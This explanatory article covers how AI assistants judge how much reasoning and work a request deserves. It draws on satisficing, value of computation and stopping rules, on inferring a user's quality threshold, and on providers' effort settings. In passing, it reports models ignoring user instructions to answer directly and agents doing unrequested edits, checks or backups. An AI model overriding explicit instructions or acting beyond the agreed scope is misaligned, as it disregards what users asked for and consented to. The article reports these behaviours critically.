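# How AI Assistants Judge How Much Effort a Request Deserves

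## What an assistant has to weigh before it stops

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to carry out requests made in ordinary language. People ask it for a synonym, a holiday plan, a software fix or a summary of a contract. These requests deserve very different amounts of work, and the person asking rarely says how much. For each request, the assistant therefore has to decide how good the result must be, how much reasoning and work that takes, and when to stop. Economists and statisticians studied such decisions decades before language models existed, and researchers who work on assistants have borrowed many of their concepts.

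### Tokens, traces and agents

A language model writes its output one token at a time. A token is roughly a short word or part of a longer one, and providers bill by the token. Some models answer at once. As Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026), a reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, a text that works through the question step by step. Providers often hide the trace from users, who still wait while the model writes it and usually pay for its tokens. An agent is a model that works in a loop in which it calls a tool such as a terminal or a search engine, reads the result, and then makes the next call or finishes. An agent's effort therefore includes actions, such as opening files, running tests, and editing, as well as text.

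Writing more can help because each new token depends on the text before it. Once the model has written a partial result, it can build on it, check it or discard it. Developers encourage this in training. Raschka describes a method that rewards a model only for its final answers in mathematics and code, where a program can check them. Models trained this way learn to backtrack and correct their own mistakes.

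Reasoning before answering can make a model more accurate, but it also makes the model write more. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, gave three small models questions in school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. When the models reasoned first, average accuracy rose from 50.7% to 56.6% for one, from 55.5% to 63.7% for another and from 52.7% to 57.5% for the third, and they wrote between 148 and 194 extra tokens per question. Reasoning mattered much more for the arithmetic and logic questions, where immediate answers did badly, than for the common-sense ones. Today's models are far stronger, but developers still offer the same trade-off. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, for instance, came out in July 2026 with five or six effort settings per model, which control how much the model reasons and works.

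More computation does not reliably improve an answer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which longer reasoning was often uncorrelated with correctness and sometimes made answers less accurate. The paper's own experiments suggest that models have usable information about when to stop, but that the usual way of generating text obscures it. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested agents on four benchmarks with three leading models. Agents that explicitly chose what work to do next kept improving as their allowance grew, over ranges where agents without that step often levelled off. An assistant therefore has to judge both how much effort to make and which work can still change the result.

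### Good enough and best

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed a model in which a chooser starts with an aspiration level, which divides satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. The chooser then examines options in turn and takes the first that reaches that level. Simon called this satisficing. He rejected the assumption that people know every option, work out every consequence and pick the best, because he saw no evidence that they do this, or could, in situations of any complexity.

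Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, so that offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory. He answered the objection that any rational seller would prefer $25,000 by pointing out that the seller may never face the two offers side by side. Offers can arrive one at a time, and the seller must take or refuse each before seeing the next. Aiming for "good enough" can also save a great deal of thought. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking only for a clearly winning position, he cut the lines to examine to fewer than a hundred in each of two positions he tried.

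An optimiser doesn't have to search forever either. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described the economist George Stigler's account of buying a used car. Stigler's buyer counts the cost of searching and stops when visiting one more dealer would cost as much as the expected gain, so this buyer also settles for less than the best car in town.

In some situations the two approaches give exactly the same advice. The textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models* works through one of them. A seller pays a fixed cost *c* to see each offer, and every offer comes independently from the same known distribution. The best policy is to accept the first offer that reaches a fixed value *V*, where *V* solves

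E[max(X − V, 0)] = c.

The left side is the average amount by which the next offer, X, would beat *V* (counting zero when it falls short), and the right side is the cost of seeing that offer. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *c* is at most one half, the solution is V = 1 − √(2c). At a cost of 0.02 per offer, the seller should take the first offer of 0.8 or more; at 0.005, the first of 0.9 or more. An observer could not tell the seller who faces the 0.02 cost from a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8. Letting the seller go back to earlier offers changes nothing, because the best policy never uses that option.

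The agreement depends on what the seller knows. Simon derived an optimal acceptance price for the house in an appendix, but noted that computing it takes virtually complete information about future offers. A seller without that information will start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. In his Nobel lecture, Simon traced his doubts to a 1930s field study of playgrounds in Milwaukee, where two officials could not agree how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. The textbook answer was to balance the marginal returns of the two, but nobody could measure those returns. An assistant often has the same problem, because no one knows how a user's satisfaction with a holiday plan rises with the number of tokens used to produce it.

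Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than sixty years of work on the idea and found that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective when they are not. This suggests that assistants should judge effort by weighing the benefits of more work against its drawbacks, and use a satisficing threshold as a practical way to approximate that judgement.

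Simon's seller sets the aspiration level and lives with the outcome, whereas an assistant works to the user's quality threshold, the level at which the user would accept the result as it stands. Simon expected aspirations to fall when satisfactory options prove hard to find, which is sensible for a person selling their own house. An assistant that quietly lowered the user's threshold because the task was hard would hand over a result the user would not accept. It can stop in such a case, but it should say that the result falls short.

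### The value of one more step

The decision rule is short: go on only if the expected gain from the next step exceeds its cost. Computer scientists call the difference between the two the value of computation. De Sabbata and colleagues take their definition from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who worked on the problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s:

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ′ E(U(a′) | b′) − maxₐ E(U(a) | b) ] − cost(c)

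Here *b* stands for what the system currently believes, *c* for a computation it could perform, and *b′* for its beliefs afterwards. *U* is the worth of an action, such as delivering a particular answer. The first term inside the brackets is the expected worth of the best answer after the computation, and the second is the expected worth of the best answer available now. The outer E averages over the computation's possible results. If no computation has a positive value, the system should stop thinking and act.

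A computation is worth doing only if it might change what the system does. Suppose an assistant has added up a restaurant bill and would give the same total whatever a further check showed. The check would then have no benefit, however careful it was, and its net value would be negative by the amount of time and computation it used.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when James Matheson applied the theory of the value of information to computation itself and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search this way. Russell and Wefald later used the idea in a program that played Othello. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes an early serious application, a system that estimated the expected value of computation to decide how much effort to spend before acting in a high-stakes area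 of medicine. The field came to be called metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. Its most basic decision, according to the introductory text *Metareasoning*, is whether to act or keep reasoning.

Statisticians reached the same conclusion through the theory of optimal stopping. A stopping rule determines whether to continue, based on what is known so far. The simplest useful rule, described in the chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, is to stop as soon as the reward for stopping now is at least as large as the expected reward for continuing one more stage and then stopping.

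This one-step rule is known to stop too early in some cases. If stopping is worth 1 now, 0 after one step, 2 after two steps, and 0 any later, the rule stops immediately and misses the 2. An agent that repairs software can make the same mistake. If a program fails for two separate reasons, it will still fail after one is fixed, so the first repair appears to gain nothing. Hay and colleagues explain the tendency to stop too early in a similar way, noting that changing one's mind about what to do often takes more than one computation.

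Provided an optimal policy exists, going on is right whenever looking one step ahead favours it. Advice to stop is less reliable. It can be trusted in what statisticians call monotone problems, where the one-step rule, once it favours stopping, would favour stopping at every later stage whatever happened in between (problems with no final deadline need some further conditions). Polishing a paragraph is probably close to monotone, since each pass tends to find less to fix, but hunting for a bug often is not.

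Russell and Wefald's fuller definition, as given in *Learning to select computations* (2017), avoids this problem. It measures the improvement from performing a computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for all the computation in that sequence. So in practice, "the next step" has to mean a stretch of work long enough to make a difference, which is usually more than a single token or terminal command.

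An assistant can stop too late or too early. Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer, and harmful overthinking turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Underthinking is stopping before doing the reasoning needed for an acceptable answer. Agents can also do excess work, which means taking actions beyond what the task and the available evidence call for, such as unrequested edits, checks or backups.

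### Three unknowns and a worked example

To apply the rule, an assistant needs three quantities that it can rarely observe directly. The first is the quality threshold, which only the user knows, and sometimes not until they see a result. The second is the quality reached so far, which tests can partly measure for a program but not for a condolence letter. The third is the gain from continuing, which the assistant has to predict before doing the work.

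Suppose an assistant had good estimates of all three. Its present result has a 95% chance of being acceptable to the user, and thirty more seconds of work would raise that to 96%. The extra work would therefore prevent one failure in every hundred such requests.

If a failure wastes two minutes of the user's time, perhaps to notice the mistake and ask again, the expected gain from more work is one hundredth of 120 seconds, or 1.2 seconds. The extra work takes thirty seconds, so the assistant should stop. If a failure wastes ten hours, because the user builds a day's work on the result before finding the error, the expected gain is one hundredth of 36,000 seconds, or 360 seconds, and the assistant should go on. Only the consequences of failure differ between the two cases. The expected gain equals the thirty seconds of extra work when a failure wastes fifty minutes.

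The arithmetic counts a second of waiting the same as a second lost later, and it leaves out the cost of tokens. Both simplifications are easy to correct. A user who has gone to lunch loses little by waiting, so further work is easier to justify. Token costs can be added to the cost of each step once someone puts a monetary value on the user's time.

The one-step flaw does not affect the first answer. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the two-minute case, perfect information would at most remove the remaining 5% risk, saving six seconds on average, so no plan that begins with a thirty-second step can save more time than it takes. In the ten-hour case, the limit is 1,800 seconds, enough for sixty such steps.

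The assistant should normally stop well short of that ceiling. If each further half-minute removed a fifth of the remaining risk, as the first one does, the ten-hour case would justify twelve half-minute steps, or six minutes, and end with a 99.7% chance of an acceptable result. The rule thus requires a surer result when the stakes are high, but still sets a definite point at which even a careful assistant has done enough.

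### Difficulty and stakes

Difficulty and stakes are easy to confuse. Difficulty is how much work a good answer takes. Stakes are how good the answer has to be, which depends on how bad a failure would be. Converting a drug dose from one unit to another is easy arithmetic with high stakes, while a party riddle can be very hard with low stakes.

Difficulty alone doesn't determine how much effort a request deserves. On a hard problem, thirty more seconds of work may raise the chance of success considerably, say from 40% to 55%. But if a failure wastes only two minutes, that improvement saves an average of eighteen seconds, so the assistant should stop. The extra work would have to raise the chance of success by 25 percentage points to save as much time as it takes.

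Most research on reasoning effort measures difficulty and leaves out stakes. For example, De Sabbata and colleagues base their training method on the value of computation. They reward a reasoning trace for how much it increases the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the trace's length. A single constant sets the weight of that penalty for every question. The method did make models adapt to difficulty. One model wrote 27 tokens on average for easy questions and about 100 for hard ones. But nothing in the reward could make a model take more care over a question about a drug dose than over an equally difficult riddle.

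Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, note that existing methods set the amount of computation for each problem separately, some with budgets that depend on difficulty. Their experiment is one of the few to vary what an answer is worth. They gave seven models mathematics exams of five, ten or twenty questions, with a single budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The models could see how many points each question was worth. In one version, the researchers assigned points at random, so value was unrelated to difficulty. They then measured how closely the tokens spent on a question tracked its value and its difficulty, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

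| Questions in the exam | Effort and difficulty | Effort and point value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| 20 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

Models put more effort into harder questions, at least in the shorter exams, but hardly more into questions worth more points. In the longest exam, a question's position mattered more than its difficulty or points. The correlation between effort and position was −0.48, as models worked hard on the first questions and neglected the later ones. Asking the models to plan their budget did not help them direct effort toward questions worth more points. In the twenty-question exam, it led five openly available models to do substantial work on 54% of the questions instead of 40%, but the correlation between effort and points fell from +0.16 to +0.08.

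Exam points are an imperfect stand-in for stakes. They measure the benefit of a right answer, while a user's stakes lie mostly in the harm a wrong one does. The models also had to divide a shared budget among questions, which a single request does not require. Most of the models were small, and none was among the strongest commercial systems of late 2026. The result is good evidence that skill at solving problems does not by itself make a model sensitive to their value, but weaker evidence about how today's best assistants treat an ordinary request.

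Fan and colleagues think the difficulty effect occurs because models react to difficulty rather than plan for it, and keep going once they have started on a hard question. This explanation is plausible well beyond exams. Difficulty shows up during the work, in failed attempts and steps that don't fit together, but the stakes don't. Adding up figures doesn't reveal what the user will do with the total, so an assistant has to infer that from the request and its context.

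## Reading from a request how good the result must be

An assistant can judge how good a result the user needs from the wording of the request, the purpose and setting of the task, and what the user did with earlier results. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe a unified way to use such evidence. They treat what a person does as a choice among options, some of them unspoken, and ask what the person must want for that choice to make sense. They write about robots, but the same reasoning applies to assistants.

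### Instructions about speed and length

A word such as "quick" is ambiguous. The user may want the answer soon, may want a short answer, or may be happy with a rough one, and only the last of these lowers the threshold for how good the result must be. A length limit restricts how much the user has to read, not how much work the answer takes. For example, a lawyer may need hours to write a fifty-word verdict on a contract. A deadline is the latest time at which the result is still useful, but the user might prefer a plainer result an hour earlier.

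Jeon and colleagues show how to infer what a person wants from what they could have said but didn't. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning. Similarly, an assistant asked to fix a typo in the second line could do so by rewriting the whole page, but a user who wanted a rewrite would probably have asked for one. The inference is weaker when a user leaves out a phrase such as "in detail", because many people don't think about effort when they type a request.

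Brevity instructions can also change how often a model is right. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) looks at problems on which large models do worse than small ones. The large models scored 66.5% when told to reason briefly and 61.7% when told to give only the answer. The paper concludes that some reasoning helps on these problems, but that models write more than is best when they aren't told to be brief.

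Taking such an instruction literally can therefore make the answer worse. *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025) tested prompts that told reasoning models to skip their reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply when a model complied on a question that needed reasoning. Some models reasoned anyway, which protected their accuracy. In models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, the instruction could still help even when overridden, because it led them to drop verbose steps and keep the core of the argument. Models trained to imitate example solutions got worse even when they did reason.

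Overriding the user is sometimes less benign. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites studies in which models ignored an instruction to answer directly, or discarded a correct answer they had been given and started thinking again. Someone who asks for a quick answer to a hard question usually still wants it to be correct, so some reasoning helps them, but more reasoning doesn't help someone who has already supplied the correct answer.

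### Stakes, audience and use

Without such instructions, the assistant has to look for signs of how much harm a failure would do. In the earlier worked example, the extra work was worthwhile once a failure wasted more than fifty minutes. A small error can waste more than that if it reaches many people. A mistake in a notice that wastes half a minute for each of 200 readers wastes 100 minutes in total.

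The same request can have very different stakes. "Summarise this lease" might come from a student curious about tenancy law or from a tenant who will sign this afternoon. The assistant should raise its estimate of how good the result must be when the user mentions a signature, a patient, a client or a public release, and lower it when the user says something like "just for me" or "first draft".

An assistant should take more care when a mistake would be hard to undo. An error in an email does little harm while the email is still a draft, but perhaps a great deal once a client has read it. For the same reason, an agent should put more effort into checking a command that permanently deletes files than a paragraph that the user will read before anyone else does.

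An assistant can also find clues in the setting. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot can learn something about a household from a row of neatly aligned shoes, because someone took the trouble to arrange them. If a robot can cross a room by a paved path or a carpet, it can infer from a pristine carpet that people avoid walking there. Likewise, a software project in which every function has a test suggests that its owner expects tests with new code, while a folder of half-finished experiments suggests that its owner does not. The user spends no time providing these clues, but they show what people did before, which may not be what they want for this task.

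### Corrections and silent acceptance

Earlier exchanges provide more evidence about the particular user. When a user edits a result, the assistant can infer that they preferred the edited version to the original. Likewise, a user who interrupts a long run has chosen to stop the assistant rather than let it finish. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative, since someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it.

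Ratings require more careful interpretation. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner based on how its performance compared with their expectations. Someone who expected little may therefore give a thumbs-up to a mediocre result.

Acceptance without edits is the most common signal and one of the hardest to interpret. Suppose an assistant thinks that the lowest quality a user will accept is equally likely to be 60, 80 or 95 on a scale of 100. If it delivers a 97 and the user accepts, the assistant learns nothing about the threshold, because a user with any of the three would have accepted. If it delivers an 85 to a user who always checks, acceptance rules out the threshold of 95. If the user overlooks a shortfall 30% of the time, acceptance of the 85 only lowers the probability of that threshold from 33% to 13%.

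An assistant that always delivers better results than users need can satisfy many of them without learning how much less they would have accepted. To find out, it would have to deliver somewhat less when a disappointing result would do little harm.

Jeon and colleagues also combine signals by multiplying the probabilities of each one given what the person wants. This works only if the signals are independent once the person's wants are fixed, and in a chat they often aren't. Being in a hurry may lead a user to write "quick", skip checking the result and send no complaint. An assistant that counted these as three separate signs of a low threshold would become far too confident that the threshold is low.

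### What choices reveal about tolerance

To turn choices into estimates, Jeon and colleagues use a formula from psychology and economics called the Boltzmann model. Let *r(c)* be the reward of option *c*, a number for how good its outcome is for the person. The probability that the person chooses *c* from a set of options is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options *c′*. The rationality coefficient β controls how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to choosing the best option every time.

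Jeon and colleagues connect this formula to Simon's satisficing. They describe a satisficer as someone whose average reward falls short of the best available by an amount ε:

E[r(c)] = max r(c) − ε.

Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall, ε. Jeon and colleagues pick the one with the greatest entropy, which assumes nothing further about the person. This pattern is given by the Boltzmann formula, and each ε corresponds to exactly one value of the formula's parameter, β. A perfect chooser has ε near zero and a very large β. For a random chooser, β is zero and ε is the gap between the best option and the average one.

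Suppose a user chooses between two drafts, one of which is better by one unit of reward. A user who picks the worse draft one time in ten has an average shortfall of 0.1, which gives β ≈ 2.2. A user who picks it one time in four has an average shortfall of 0.25, which gives β ≈ 1.1. Based on that estimate, the second user should pick the worse draft only about one time in ten if the gap grew to two units.

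In this result, ε is the average shortfall, not a limit on each choice. Simon's house seller never takes an offer below the aspiration level, whereas the first user above sometimes takes a draft that is a full unit worse, ten times the average. The equivalence Jeon and colleagues claim between satisficing and Boltzmann rationality therefore holds only for their averaged version of satisficing. Given enough choices, an observer could distinguish a Boltzmann-rational person from one who accepts everything above a fixed line and rejects everything below it.

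A more serious limitation is that β and the reward appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. A user who picks the worse draft one time in four might value the better draft one unit more, with β ≈ 1.1, or two units more, with β ≈ 0.55. The choices are the same in both cases, but the average shortfall is 0.25 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

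An assistant cannot tell from a person's choices alone whether they are careful and barely mind a difference in quality, or careless and mind it a lot. Doing less is safe for the careful person, but it would cause the careless one losses that they don't notice until later. To tell the two apart, the assistant needs some outside measure of what the difference is worth, such as the time a mistake would waste or the money at risk.

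The observer also has to know what the options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that wrongly guessing a person's unstated options can lead to wrong conclusions about what that person wants. A user who accepts a weak summary may have been choosing between that summary and another five minutes of explaining. In that case, the observer can conclude that a better summary wasn't worth five more minutes to the user, but not that the user liked the one they got.

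### Several qualities, several thresholds

A result has more than one quality. A user may want the most helpful answer possible, but need it only to be polite enough and short enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) builds a method called SITAlign on this idea. It maximises one objective and requires the others only to reach a threshold. In slightly simplified notation, SITAlign chooses the probabilities π of the next token so as to

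maximise E[Q₁] − κ · D(π, π₀), subject to E[Qᵢ] ≥ tᵢ for every other quality *i*.

Each Q is the finished response's expected score on one quality if the model picks a given token now. Q₁ is the score for the main objective, and tᵢ is the threshold for quality *i*. D measures how far the new probabilities are from those of the original model, π₀, and κ sets the penalty for that difference.

SITAlign works while the model is writing, so it needs no retraining:

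1. It takes ten candidates for the next token from the original model.
2. For each candidate, it estimates the scores of the finished response. A baseline model continues the text, and separate scoring models rate the outcome on each quality.
3. It calculates a weight for each threshold. The weight is zero if the response is on course to clear the threshold comfortably, and positive if the threshold is restricting the choice. An exact calculation would be too slow, so SITAlign uses an approximation.
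4. It raises the probabilities of the candidates with the best weighted scores, picks a token and starts again.

The paper first checks whether a threshold makes sense for harmlessness. A small model, Zephyr-7B, wrote 20 responses to each test prompt, and a scoring model rated them between −36 and 0. OpenAI's GPT-4 then judged which responses were harmless. More than 90% of the responses that scored above −12 were harmless, which suggests that raising the score much further would bring little benefit.

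The main experiments compare SITAlign with a method called MOD, which maximises a weighted mix of all the qualities. GPT-4 again acted as judge, and each method's score was how often GPT-4 rated its response at least as good as the baseline model's. SITAlign had to reach 50% on the secondary quality. It beat MOD on helpfulness by 22.3% when the secondary quality was harmlessness, and by about 10% when it was humour. SITAlign also beat MOD when the aim was a good summary that stayed faithful to its source. MOD did better on the secondary qualities, as expected of a method that keeps maximising them. When the researchers raised the threshold, the secondary quality improved and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell.

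These results support the claim that maximizing every quality can make the most important one worse. They don't show that a model can find the right thresholds, because the researchers set those in advance using GPT-4's judgements. GPT-4 also graded the results. The researchers acknowledge that acceptable thresholds vary between users, contexts and tasks, and propose refining them with human feedback, but no user set a threshold in the experiments. All three base models were also small by 2026 standards.

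SITAlign does not save effort either. It evaluates ten possible continuations for every token and maximises its main objective without limit. To save effort, an assistant would instead have to look for the least work that meets every threshold, including the one for helpfulness.

### When the wording misleads

Long or elaborate wording can make a simple request look hard. *When Simple Problems Wear Complex Costumes*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studied models that can switch between reasoning and answering directly. It reports that long or complicated wording easily led these models to treat simple problems as hard and reason needlessly.

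The researchers trained a model in two stages to correct this. They first showed it simple problems in both concise and redundant wording, to teach it to treat the two versions alike. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing between reasoning and a direct answer based on the problem's real complexity. The trained model used less computation with no loss of accuracy, and misleading wording affected it less.

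This experiment concerns difficulty, and its lesson applies less simply to how good the result must be. Padding doesn't make a sum harder, but someone who writes three careful paragraphs about a birthday speech probably cares about the speech. The extra sentences may also contain requirements, such as who will be in the room. A model that learned to ignore length altogether might waste less reasoning on easy sums but miss evidence about what the user would accept. It has to separate words that add a requirement or show why the result matters from words that only repeat the question.

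None of these experiments tests whether an assistant can infer a user's quality threshold in ordinary chat. A direct test would give people several versions of a result, made with different amounts of work, and record the lowest-quality version each person would use unchanged. It would then compare those choices with the assistant's guesses from the request alone. Varying the stakes while keeping the task the same would show whether the assistant was estimating the threshold or only the task's difficulty.

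### Asking instead of guessing

An assistant can also ask the user, but to do this well it has to recognise why it is uncertain. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) points out that an agent shopping for a shirt may have low confidence because many shirts are similar or because the user never mentioned a size. Comparing the shirts more carefully helps with the first problem, but only the user can supply the size.

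Matsnev's method has the agent report two numbers at every step. One is its confidence that the next action will help, and the other is its uncertainty about the request, from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one that lacks critical details. If the uncertainty reaches a set cutoff, the agent asks the user for clarification. The method requires only a change to the prompt, so it works with commercial models whose internals are hidden.

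Matsnev tested the method with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which were deliberately missing necessary information. The F1 score is higher when an agent asks about incomplete tasks and lower when it asks needless questions. On the household tasks, the method's average score was 73% higher than that of a method using a single confidence number, and 36% higher than that of a similar method that also stored its earlier confidence. On the shopping tasks, Matsnev's method beat both with all five models.

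The details missing from these tasks are facts about the goal, such as a colour, rather than how good the result must be. F1 also doesn't account for the user's time, and real users may leave out essential details in far fewer than half of their requests. A fixed cutoff stays the same however serious a wrong guess would be.

Suppose an assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that a rough summary will do and a 20% chance that the user needs a careful one. An unneeded careful summary wastes one minute of waiting. A rough summary wastes five minutes if the user needed a careful one, because the user has to notice the problem and ask again. On average, a careful summary therefore wastes 0.8 minutes and a rough one wastes one minute, so the careful summary is the better choice.

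| Chance that a rough summary will do | Expected loss if rough | Expected loss if careful | Cost of a 20-second question | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 seconds | 48 seconds | 20 seconds | Ask |
| 95% | 15 seconds | 57 seconds | 20 seconds | Write the rough summary |

A question is worth asking only if the delay would be less of a burden than the expected loss from acting on the best guess. This assumes the user can say what they would accept before seeing a result. A question probably takes roughly twenty seconds if the user is at the screen, but it could hold up the job for hours if they have left an agent to work alone, so it is best to ask about quality at the start.

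The assistant should also choose what kind of question to ask. Jeon and colleagues propose picking the kind expected to yield the most information, and note that the calculation can easily account for the person's time. In their simulations, demonstrations of the desired behaviour were most informative at the beginning, when the robot knew little, and comparisons between two options became more useful later, for fine-tuning. An assistant might similarly begin by asking for an example of a report the user liked, and later offer two versions of a paragraph to choose between.

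Some approaches let the user influence the result without stopping the work. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that GPT-5.4 Thinking, introduced in March 2026, can show a plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it works. An assistant can also deliver a modest version and let the user request more, which suits tasks where a first version does no harm. But repeated offers of more work can annoy users. Also in March 2026, OpenAI changed another model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to use fewer teasers such as "If you want…".

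### What developers tell their models

Developers publish some of the guidance that shapes these judgements. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists two relevant defaults from an early edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. One was "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", and the other told the assistant to ask clarifying questions when necessary. The model still has to decide how to balance these competing aims.

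The current edition, of October 29, 2026, relies even more on judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values as well as specific instructions, so that they can act sensibly where the instructions give no guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance and added a subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer. This fits the case for learning from earlier exchanges, though interpreting silence is still difficult.

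Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples teach little about difficult cases, because several considerations already settle their answers. This matters for judging effort, where the difficult cases are those with conflicting signals, such as a request for a "quick" answer about a drug dose.

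OpenAI has given firmer guidance on how much work agents may do. In principles added in September 2025, it compares the assistant to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The assistant may act only where the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the actions, subgoals and costs involved, and it should prefer reversible steps and cause little disruption. Under these principles, an agent may not take on extra tasks just to be thorough.

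Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a similar role for its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. It asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. A reply can therefore do too little or too much. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably expects the facts to stay correct without having to say so, and probably doesn't expect a new argument.

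Developers also adjust the length of answers directly, outside these documents. According to release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise in ChatGPT for Free, Go and signed-out users on the day it published its new Spec. It left the main GPT-6 model unchanged for Plus and Pro subscribers. The usual length of an answer therefore depends partly on the user's plan, which is a poor guide to how good a particular answer must be.

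## Choosing an effort level before the work begins

Most large providers now offer effort settings, with levels such as low, medium and high. A person or a default sets the level before the assistant starts writing, and the model then adapts its effort to each request within that level.

### Who sets the level

Users of the Claude app can choose the level from a menu. Anthropic marks one level as the default for each model and warns that higher levels use up a subscriber's limits faster. A company that builds a product on a model usually sets the level in its code, through the API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model. Its customers may never learn that there was a choice. ChatGPT has at times also used a router, which picks a model for each request.

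If nobody sets a level, the provider's default applies. Defaults differ between models, even within one company.

| Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 4 Argon | low, medium, high | medium |

The Claude entries come from Anthropic's developer guide *Effort*, the GPT entry from OpenAI's model guide, and the Gemini entry from Google's *Gemini thinking*. Some models also accept "none", which turns reasoning off, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does not.

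The same level can stand for different amounts of work. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and it advises developers to retest the levels when they change models. The default level also changed, from high in Opus 5 to medium in Opus 5.5. Levels with the same name are even harder to compare across companies, partly because companies train these settings in different ways.

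### What the level changes

According to Anthropic, the effort level affects every token Claude produces, including those in its reasoning, reply and tool calls. At lower levels, Claude tends to combine several operations in one tool call and to start work without announcing a plan. At higher levels, it may make more tool calls, explain its plan first, and write longer summaries and more code comments.

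On Fable 5.2, the effort level barely affects how long replies are, so Anthropic tells developers who want shorter replies to ask for them in the prompt. Someone who chooses low effort to get a short answer may get a long one with less thought behind it.

Anthropic suggests starting Fable 5.2 at high effort, which already provides most of the gain in capability. The max level is slower and more expensive than xhigh, often for only a small gain. In its migration guide, Anthropic warns that Opus 5 at max can overthink simpler tasks. At low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check in long agent prompts.

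OpenAI similarly recommends xhigh effort only where a developer's own tests show a clear benefit, and describes effort as a "tuning knob" rather than the main remedy for poor quality. For long agent tasks, it tells developers to define what counts as done and how the model should check its work, which amounts to writing down a quality threshold.

OpenAI also recommends high effort for "high-value tasks" as well as hard ones, which makes the setting one of the few ways a person who knows the stakes can communicate them. The setting is coarse, because a pharmacy's app that always runs at high effort applies the same level to a question about opening hours as to one about a drug dose. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now let developers change the level during a conversation on some models, but the developer's software then has to tell the two kinds of question apart.

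### How a model adapts within a level

Providers call the second part of the decision adaptive or dynamic thinking. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude assesses how complex each request is and decides whether reasoning would improve the answer. A simple factual question may get an immediate reply, while a difficult bug leads to a long reasoning trace. At low effort, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, and at high effort, it reasons on most requests that would benefit from it.

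No effort level guarantees that Claude will reason about a particular request. When Claude is working as an agent and only has to process a tool result, it can skip reasoning even at the max level. Claude also tends to reason less per request as a conversation grows longer, so a question asked late may get less thought than it would have at the start.

Google and OpenAI also say their models reason less on simple requests and more on complex ones. None of the three companies lists how serious a mistake would be among the factors that affect how much a model reasons. This fits the exam experiment described earlier, in which models put more effort into harder questions but hardly more into those worth more points.

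Users can also ask for more or less thinking in the message itself. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" for more, or "Answer directly without deliberating" for less, though the second phrase doesn't reliably work on Haiku 5.5.

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Developers who want a strict limit can cap output tokens, but a cap does not help the model decide what to do. Google says its cap cuts the model off without changing how the model allocates its reasoning. A request that reaches the cap during reasoning can return an empty answer, and the developer still pays for the reasoning tokens.

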